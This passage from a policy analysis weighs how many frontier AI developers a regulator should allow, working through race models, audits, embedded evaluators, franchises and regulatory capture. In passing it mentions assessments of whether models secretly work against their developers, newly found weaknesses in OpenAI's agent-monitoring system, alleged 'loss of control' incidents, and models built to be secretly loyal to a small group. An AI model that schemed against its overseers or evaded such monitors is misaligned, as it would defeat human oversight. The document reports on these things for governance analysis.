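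With three developers, arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25 percent to each in earlier income. It is worth another *κ(N − 1)π/N*, or 2.5 percent, in better odds of winning the prize. But a catastrophe would destroy three businesses, and a developer counts only the loss of its own. Because it ignores two-thirds of the loss, a month's delay has to remove three times as much danger before the developer accepts it. Three times 2.75 percent is 8.25 percent, which splits into three parts:

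| Reason to hurry | Formula | With three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier income | *r* | 0.25% |
| Ignoring rivals' losses | *(N − 1)r* | 0.50% |
| Taking the prize from rivals | *κ(N − 1)π* | 7.50% |

With a 1 percent hurdle, a month's delay must lower the total hazard over the whole period by 0.01. When the total hazard is small, that is about one percentage point of probability.

If all the developers followed a single pace set to maximise their joint value, only the first part would remain. One of them wins the prize whatever the pace, so as a group they gain nothing from the contest. The last part is the same business stealing as in Mankiw and Whinston's entry model, except that here a firm takes customers by arriving early.

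Adding developers raises the hurdle. The prize becomes a smaller share of the industry's value, but there are more rivals to take it from, so the hurdle goes from 5.0 percent with two developers to 8.25 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Gan's scenario gives these results:

| | Computing spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
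| Two developers | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three developers | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five developers | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The model gives the same result for four developers as for five because it fixes safety research at 5 percent of computing, so no developer can use more than 95 percent for capability.

When *N* is 1, the hurdle is *r*, so a lone developer would choose the same pace as the common rule. Most of the increase in risk therefore comes from adding a second developer, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 6 to 53 percent. In the earlier example, a second developer could raise the chance of a working system by at most 25 percentage points. On Gan's numbers, a regulator who thinks a catastrophe would be at least as bad as a working system would be good would want only one developer. If the common rule may delay arrival by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe under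 it rises from 6 to 47 percent.

These numbers are only illustrative. Gan took the 75 percent risk for three developers as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then chose *κ* so that three developers would spend half their computing on capability research. When Gan uses 25 percent instead, the risk under a common rule is 3.8 percent, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Below about 11.8 percent, no value of *κ* makes three developers spend half their computing on capability research. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe were lower than that, at 5 to 10 percent, though those surveys did not cover a full-speed race.

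The risk is also sensitive to *κ*, which measures how much customers reward the first developer to arrive. Halving *κ* lowers the risk with three developers from 75 to 49 percent, slightly below the risk with two developers at the original *κ*. A measure that made it easy for customers to switch to a later model might therefore slow the race as much as removing a developer.

Gan leaves out the main reasons for wanting a second developer, redundancy and comparison, and how customers benefit from getting better AI sooner. Gan also leaves out any effect of competition on safety effort. When Gan raises the share of computing that every developer spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, three developers put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent.

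### If each developer brings its own hazard

Gan's main results assume that the developers divide a given total hazard among themselves. Four developers are then no more dangerous than two at the same pace, so adding developers increases risk only if it speeds up development. This assumption might be right if the danger depends on how advanced the models are, not on how many companies build them. It corresponds to perfectly correlated disasters in the example at the start.

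In an alternative version, each developer carries its own fixed risk, so the total risk rises with the number of developers even if none of them speeds up. If every developer kept to the pace that developers choose when there are three of them, the chance of catastrophe would be 60 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 84 percent with four.

The developers would not keep to that pace, because the hurdle also changes. The part of the hurdle that comes from the contest is highest with three developers and then falls, because the prize becomes a smaller share of the industry's value. A fourth developer might therefore make the others slow down slightly. In Gan's calculations for up to five developers, the added hazard outweighs this slowdown, and the total risk still rises.

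### Splitting a fixed pool

In both versions, each new developer brings its own computing power. When chips are scarce, a new developer may instead take some of the other developers' chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide a fixed pool of resources. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. The paper finds that splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

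A much simpler race than theirs shows why. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed, and the winner's system is safe with a probability equal to the share of its own resources that it spent on safety. A safe win is worth 1 and anything else is worth nothing. In equilibrium, each of *n* equal firms spends this share of its resources on speed:

*(n − 1)/(2n − 1)*

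Two firms spend 33 percent on speed, three spend 40 percent and five spend 44 percent. In each case, the chance of disaster equals the percentage spent on speed. A single firm has no competitor to beat, so the largest increase again comes from moving from one firm to two.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, firms race even though they expect a net loss. Suppose that a firm gains 100 if it wins and loses 100 in a catastrophe, and that there is a 40 percent chance that whoever finishes first causes one. Each of five equal firms has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 100 = −28. If the others are just as dangerous without it, a firm that drops out expects −40, because it can no longer win but still faces the same risk of catastrophe. All five would welcome a rule that stopped the race. UChicago Harris (2026), the public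 policy school where two of the researchers work, suggests that this helps explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while they invest billions.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety changes at the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, more resources may let them spend more on both safety and speed. Dziuda recommends both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A regulator following this advice would spend some of the money saved by having fewer developers on making the remaining ones safer.

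The models differ on how rivals respond when one developer slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down too if the commitment is credible. In Gan's model, their response depends on the size of the prize, and with the chosen parameter values a small slowdown doesn't change their pace. If one of three developers slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

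Developers in Gan's model would also slow down if they all published their capability research immediately. None could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own discoveries because every developer would have them at once. In practice, companies keep some findings private or publish them late, which would bring back some of the competition.

### When two rivals hold back

In these models, each developer sets its pace or safety level once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than either firm's top speed. If the more advanced firm moves beyond what is safe, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that ends their profits.

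Suppose a year of work at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race at full speed, each firm's profit grows by 10 percent a year, but they face a constant yearly hazard. If both slow to half speed so that safety keeps up, their profits grow by 5 percent a year without the hazard. Both therefore prefer to race if the hazard is below 5 percent a year.

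Between 5 and 10 percent, the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. Both would be better off going slowly, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Above 10 percent, a race between the two cannot last. By slowing down, a firm with a small lead gives up half of its own 20 percent growth but avoids a hazard worth more than that until its rival catches up. In general, with safety advancing at a fraction *g* of full speed, own progress raising profit at rate *α* and a rival's progress lowering it at rate *β*, the two limits are

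*(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α*

Two developers can therefore restrain themselves without a common rule if the danger is large enough and they recognise it. But the limits reflect only the firms' own profits. In the example, both firms would race at a hazard of 4 percent a year, which adds up to a one-in-three chance of disaster over ten years. A regulator who also counts harm to everyone else would want them to slow down at a much lower hazard. Faster progress on safety lowers both limits, which makes restraint possible at a smaller hazard.

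Restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide their most advanced models. Suppose each firm sees the other's progress only when a model is released, after a fixed delay of, say, a year, and that developing safely halves a firm's speed. A firm that secretly switches to full speed can then build a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. The rival can then speed up too, but the lead remains because both firms are now moving at the same speed.

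If the firms in the example discount future profits at 20 percent a year, restraint can last with a delay of up to about eight months when the hazard is 5.5 percent, and up to about 17 months when it is 6 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies, as Amodei proposed, could shorten the delay. Their model has only two firms, so it cannot be used to estimate how much harder restraint becomes with a third.

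Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to conflict with the finding that teams take more risks when they know each other's abilities. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can also use what it knows to respond when a rival speeds up, which discourages the rival from trying. Jensen and colleagues cite later work in which revealing teams' abilities usually reduced the risk, except in fiercely competitive races where cutting corners almost guaranteed a win.

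The regulator can get some of the benefit without telling developers everything she knows. She can compare their test results without publishing the scores. If the developers have agreed on a limit, evaluators can report whether each is keeping to it without revealing how capable its unreleased models are.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people respond to their rivals' choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after a rival had chosen it, while their own previous choice did little to predict their next one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play such races and found no steady pattern as groups grew from three to five players, a result it describes as exploratory. Neither experiment can show how a company with billions of dollars at stake would behave.

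### Competing on safety

Rivals may also make each other safer, as Amodei believes, by copying good practices or exposing faults. In the example at the start of this section, where disasters are independent, two developers would be as safe as one if each developer's chance of causing a disaster fell from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. That could happen if each found half of its rival's most dangerous flaws in time and the rival fixed them.

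Rivals are more likely to compete on safety when customers can tell which product is safer. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. A company that sells an AI model to hospitals has a similar reason to make the model's answers reliable. It has less reason to stop the model from helping someone else make a weapon, since the hospitals would not notice the improvement.

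*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why more developers might help. When developers invest in safety together, the investment becomes more valuable as more of them take part. With suitable rules, cooperating can be each developer's best choice whatever the others do. This would support having several developers if they shared their safety research, but a developer trying to win customers by being the safest has a reason to keep its best methods secret.

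The joint tests by OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence that rivals will look for faults in each other's models, though there is no clear sign that the results changed either company's conduct. Both companies had agreed to the tests, and a company with something to hide could have refused.

Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. The heads of several companies quickly supported Amodei's call to slow down, although a company gives up much less by supporting a proposal than by slowing down alone. OpenAI paused some of its training that autumn, after its own safety failures and without waiting for its rivals to stop. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing in September that no laboratory had solved safety well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His statement is hard to reconcile with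 the idea that competition was already making developers careful enough.

Better safety methods might also lead developers to go faster. In one of Gan's scenarios, three developers' safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If they kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they raise the share of computing they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. The faster pace cancels about a quarter of the possible reduction in risk.

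The effect of a new competitor also depends on its goals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can sometimes improve welfare. According to UChicago Harris, a government project designed to put safety before speed could be a safer route to AGI and encourage private developers to be more careful. In the same model, a company that enters to win the commercial prize would have the opposite effect, even with the same computing power.

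## Arrangements between one developer and several

Regulators have options between a monopoly and several independent companies. They can send auditors into a single developer, make companies bid for one exclusive licence, have several companies adapt the same model, or keep several developers and limit how fast they advance.

| Arrangement | What it keeps | What it saves | Effect on failure correlation ρ |
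|---|---|---|---|
| One developer with outside auditors | Part of the gain from comparison | The second training programme | There is no second developer to fail separately |
| Bidding for one franchise | A choice of producer and pressure to be honest about costs | Training costs, but only if bidding comes first | Only the winner still operates |
| One base model that several companies adapt | Competition over price and the finished product | Most training costs | Rises, because every product has the base model's flaws |
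| Separate teams in one project | Some variety of methods | Shared data, computing and administration | Depends on how much one management decides for all |
| Several developers under one speed limit | Redundancy and comparison | Little money, but much of the hazard from racing | Unchanged, unless the rule prescribes a method |

### Auditing one developer

In the yardstick scheme described earlier, a firm that claimed high cost received 2 if its rival reported low cost and 12 if its rival also reported high cost. Armstrong and Sappington show that a regulator with only one firm can replace the rival's report with an audit. The audit can be quite inaccurate. If it gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, payments of 2 and 12 again remove the gain from lying. Auditing has the same limits as the yardstick scheme, because a less accurate audit requires larger penalties.

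The regulator needs to audit only some claims. In the example where buyers want 10 − *p* units, a low-cost firm can make 12 by claiming high cost. Suppose an audit always finds the true cost, and a firm caught lying has to return the 12 and pay a fine of 12. Auditing half of all high-cost claims is then enough to remove the gain from lying. Since the firm has a high cost half the time, the regulator pays for an audit a quarter of the time. If profit has no weight, the public gains 25 minus a quarter of the price of an audit, compared with 20 under the best rule without audits. The public gained 21.5 with two unregulated competitors with independent costs, so regulation with audits is better if an audit's price is below 14, even if the second competitor's fixed cost were zero.

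With a fine of 108, the regulator would need to audit only one high-cost claim in ten, but she has to commit to the audits. Once the firm is honest, every audit confirms what it reported, so a regulator short of money will be tempted to stop auditing, and the firm can then lie without being caught.

Audits look cheap compared with a second frontier developer. A hundred evaluators at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. That is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual spending on computing for training, research and internal use, if it continued at the rate of the first half of 2026.

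Auditors can also look for a flaw that every developer shares, which a comparison of results would miss. But they can't take over a failed developer's customers, and Armstrong and Sappington point out that only a second supplier lets the regulator change who produces. In the redundancy example, an independent second developer lowers the chance of having no working system from 30 to 9 percent. To match that benefit, audits would have to lower a single developer's chance of failure to 9 percent.

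### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" at his company too. By late November, both companies had signed agreements with outside evaluators, on very different terms.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given employee-level access to six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They have company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model design. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may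 say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by Mowshowitz, sets out the terms. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

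This falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may report any refusal to confirm.

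The more serious gap, Mowshowitz notes, is that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. An audit also loses much of its value if the company decides where the auditor looks. An auditor who would have an 80 percent chance of finding a certain flaw with full access has about a 40 percent chance when examining a random half of the company's work. If the company knows about the flaw and chooses which half to show, the chance may be close to zero.

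Before these agreements, outside evaluators often got limited access to models, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. AI agents may also overlook the same faults as the models they are investigating.

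Outside evaluators have nevertheless criticised the companies that gave them access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. A regulator could not have learned either of these things by comparing the two companies' published scores.

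### Who pays the auditor

METR's *Featured Research* discloses that METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic directly pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such arrangements, arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. An evaluator may also hope to sell itself to the company. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

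Rival developers can audit each other's models without charging a fee. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were aligned at least as well as its own models overall, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. But the companies tested only models that were already public, and neither is likely to let a competitor watch its next training run.

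Company staff must also feel free to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

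METR works at both companies, so it could provide the comparison that a regulator would otherwise get from rivals' reports. But it has been reluctant to do so publicly, and says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. This may help METR keep the companies' voluntary cooperation. A regulator with legal powers could ask for the comparison in confidence. The regulator should also want more than one evaluator, because METR may overlook the same things at both companies.

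### What the White House Accord adds

The voluntary White House Accord of 29 September made outside audits a general promise among six AI companies (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). An internal team is also to check each company's controls, and both its findings and the outside auditor's go to the board committee.

The Accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. Until they do, six companies could keep the promise with audits that cannot be compared. Common standards would make comparison easier, but companies that write them together may choose standards they already meet. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, which is a fair question, although Desai's firm sells such audits and would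 probably gain from stricter rules.

One proposal for a common audit standard comes from AVERI, an institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The institute has defined four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If companies had to state which level an audit reached, a six-week review of selected tests would be harder to mistake for a full inspection.

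ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord. The Accord calls for an assessment of whether a company's controls work, and Apollo's and Transluce's tasks fit that description. But it doesn't call for employee-level access, so OpenAI could satisfy the Accord and still break Altman's promise. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to produce documents, which no evaluator working by agreement can do.

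### Bidding for a single franchise

A franchise gives one firm the exclusive right to serve a market. Firms compete to win it, so the regulator can get some of the benefits of having two firms while only one produces.

In the 10 − *p* example, suppose two firms with independent costs report whether their unit cost is 2 or 4. The firm that reports the lower cost wins, and a coin toss decides ties. The winner charges 2 if it reported 2. If it reported 4, it charges 6, sells 4 units and hands its profit of 8 to the public, the same rule as for a single regulated firm.

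A low-cost firm that lies would keep 8 if it won. But it wins only if its rival also reports a high cost and it then wins the toss, which happens a quarter of the time, so it expects 2. An honest low-cost firm wins three-quarters of the time. It therefore needs a profit of only 2.67 when it wins, compared with 8 if there were no other bidder. At least one firm has a low cost three-quarters of the time, so the public gains

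*0.75 × (32 − 2.67) + 0.25 × 16 = 26*

One regulated firm gives 20, and two unregulated competitors give 21.5. A franchise with three bidders gives 29, because the bidders are more likely to include a low-cost firm and a firm that lies is less likely to win.

These figures leave out fixed costs. In the theory, only the winner pays a fixed cost, because firms know their costs before they build anything. Frontier developers learn their costs only after training, so companies that bid with finished models have all paid for training already. The table assumes that each training programme costs 10 and that profit has no weight.

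| | Gain before fixed costs | Training programmes | Gain after fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulated firm | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Franchise, only the winner trains | 26 | 1 | 16 |
| Franchise, both train before bidding | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| Two unregulated competitors | 21.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

The franchise is the best arrangement if firms can bid before they train, but it is worse than a single regulated firm if both bidders have to train first. A government could ask for bids based on plans, before any training. It would then pay for only one programme, but the companies would not yet know their costs, and the government could not pick the better of two finished models.

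The cost of training is not a cost of the franchise if the companies would have trained their models anyway to sell elsewhere, as when a health ministry chooses one supplier for its hospitals. Under an exclusive national licence to run frontier models, the training cost would count, because the losing bidder could not sell its model anywhere in the country and might not train another for the next auction.

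Armstrong and Sappington list three other weaknesses of franchises. First, a contract cannot specify everything that matters, which is a serious problem for safety because nobody can write down every dangerous thing a model must not do. If bidders compete on price, the one that plans to test least may win. Second, a short contract limits this damage but gives the firm less reason to invest, because it may soon lose the franchise. Third, the current holder knows the business better than any challenger, so later auctions may attract few serious bidders.

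If the current holder's investments would pass to whoever wins the next auction, it would otherwise have little reason to make them, so the regulator can favour it in that auction. If the investments would stay with the current holder, Armstrong and Sappington suggest that it can be better to favour the challenger. A trained model could pass to a successor as a set of files, but much of the knowledge of how to build the next one would stay with the staff.

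### One base model for several companies

Companies could also share the most expensive part of the work. One project would train a base model, and several companies would refine it for their own customers and compete to sell it. They would avoid duplicating most of the training costs and much of the research, but any flaw from the original training could end up in all their products.

Suppose the base model has a serious flaw with probability 0.2, and each company's own work on it fails with probability 0.125, independently of the others. Each product then fails 30 percent of the time, as in the earlier redundancy example. Two products fail together with probability

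*0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.2125*

which corresponds to a failure correlation of about 0.58. The second company raises the chance of a working product by 8.75 percentage points, compared with 21 for a fully independent developer. However many companies adapt the model, the chance that all of them fail never drops below 20 percent.

The arrangement may still be worth having because a second adapter costs much less than a second full developer. If a working system is worth 100, adapting a model costs 2 and a separate training programme costs 10, then the second adapter is worth 6.75 after its cost and an independent second developer is worth 11. But separate developers may not be independent, since they already share data, methods and suppliers. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the second developer is worth only 0.5 after its cost, and the shared base model is better. At the same correlation,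 if a working system is worth 1,000, the second developer is better, at 95 compared with 85.5 for the second adapter.

These results assume that the companies cannot repair the base model. If one of them finds a flaw and tells the others, the project can correct it once for everybody. But anyone who steals the base model gets the most valuable part of every company's product. The regulator could compare how well the companies adapt the model, but would have nothing to compare the base project with.

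Separate teams inside one project are a similar compromise. They can try different methods, as the wartime bomb programme did, while sharing data and computing. They can also report their results separately, as merged water companies do. But the same managers might impose one method on all the teams or cancel the most unusual one to save money, and competition between the teams could bring back some of the pressure to rush.

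### Several developers under one speed limit

A common speed limit addresses only the race between developers and leaves all of them in place. In Gan's scenario, such a limit removes most of the risk of catastrophe. It preserves redundancy and the ability to compare developers, but most of the duplicated cost remains because each company still trains its own models.

Whether a new company weakens the limit depends on what the limit restricts. If each company may use 100 units of computing power for research on more capable models, four companies can use 400 and a fifth raises the total to 500. The regulator could instead forbid anyone to release or use a model above a certain level of ability before a certain date. A new company would not weaken that rule, but the regulator would have to measure ability reliably, including in models that developers use only internally. Embedded evaluators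 would be well suited to this work.

A speed limit does not raise the failure correlation ρ as long as developers can choose their own methods. If the law also requires them to use particular methods to make their models safe, all of them may rely on the same mistaken technique. The regulator can reduce this risk by setting the result developers must reach and letting them decide how to reach it.

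The regulator also has to set the limit with developers she can't regulate in mind. If the developers she regulates are 12 months ahead of a foreign rival and slow to half speed while the rival keeps its pace, the rival will catch up in 24 months.

### A single Western project

Some people would go further and merge the leading Western developers into one project, mainly because of foreign rivalry. They can make a strong case. A single project would have no domestic competitor, so it wouldn't need to agree with rivals on how fast to develop AI. It could combine the companies' computing power, move further ahead of China and then use its lead to slow down when its systems become dangerous. A government would also find it easier to protect one project than three.

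The lead over China is the most important part of the case for a single project. If separate Western companies would reach a certain level of ability in 24 months and China in 30, the West would have a 6-month lead. If pooling computing power let a single project get there in 18 months, the lead would double to 12 months, and the project could spend up to a year on safety before China caught up.

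*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), from the research group Forethought, tentatively rejects this case. It agrees that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams within the project might race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies anyway.

The effect on rivalry with China is unclear. China might respond by combining its own developers. If that brought its date forward from 30 months to 24, the lead in the example would return to 6 months, and both sides would arrive half a year earlier. Bureaucracy and less innovation might also slow a large project. Forethought adds that a government that merged its companies to beat China might find it politically hard to slow down, even with a comfortable lead.

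The effect on security is just as uncertain. The main concern is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone with enough chips to run it. If each of three projects has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent. A single well-protected project could have a much lower risk, but it would also be a more attractive target, and spies might start earlier and try harder. Forethought thinks that centralising would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying. A government could also protect several companies better, or require them to improve their own security, without merging them.

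Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one company has now, and fewer people outside it would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. It could keep its best systems for itself, while competing companies have to sell theirs to keep up with each other. The project would also work more closely with the government, so each would be less of a check on the other. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize power, perhaps by building models that were secretly loyal to the group.

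Safeguards could reduce this danger. The project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, as in the shared-base arrangement, and the law could limit its right to lobby or to invest in the media. But a company with competitors loses customers if it stops selling good models. A single project has no rival for customers to turn to, so these policies would restrain it only if someone could still enforce them.

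Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note, and its most confident conclusion is that confidence isn't warranted either way. It tentatively opposes centralising, partly because it believes governments can feasibly regulate races between Western companies. Events in 2026 give that belief only weak support, since the Accord is voluntary and federal bills with stronger rules have not passed. If companies keep racing, the case for one project becomes stronger. But a government that cannot pass a law to slow companies down may also struggle to impose effective checks on a project with far more power than any company.

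### When the regulator takes the developer's side

So far the regulator has been assumed to act in the public interest, but a developer may win her over, which economists call *regulatory capture*. This seldom requires a bribe, since a company can offer officials well-paid future jobs or do them political favours.

Armstrong and Sappington describe how politicians can keep an official honest when the official sometimes learns that a firm's cost is low. In the 10 − *p* example, if a firm claiming high cost has to charge 6, a low-cost firm gains 8 when the official keeps quiet. If it costs the firm $1.25 to provide each dollar's worth of favours, it can offer the official at most 6.4. Politicians can match this with a reward of 6.4 for revealing the low cost. They can also raise the price that a firm claiming high cost must charge from 6 to 7. The firm then gains only 6 from the official's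 silence, so a reward of 4.8 is enough, but buyers pay more when the cost really is high.

AI evaluators often have an incentive to avoid damaging findings. They aren't rewarded for them, and a company that dislikes their findings can choose not to invite them back. Public funding and a legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

Capture also affects how many developers there should be. In Laffont and Tirole's model, politicians may admit a competitor against the regulator's advice. Suppose a second developer would make the public better off by 10 in half of all cases and worse off by 4 in the other half, and only the regulator knows which case applies. Following an honest regulator's advice is worth 5 on average. Following a captured regulator's advice is worth nothing, because she always advises against the second developer. Always admitting the second developer is worth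 3 on average, which is better than following the advice if the chance of capture is above 40 percent.

A single national project would make regulatory capture more likely, because a government that depends on the project for its defence and economy has strong reasons not to find fault with it. But several developers can also capture a regulator together, as Ferguson's remark about "moat-digging" suggests.

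The argument for a bias towards competition also depends on mistakes doing fairly little harm. If the public would lose 20 instead of 4 when the wrong developer was admitted, it would lose 5 on average from a policy of always admitting one. Politicians would then do better to follow the regulator's advice, even if they were sure the existing developer had captured her.
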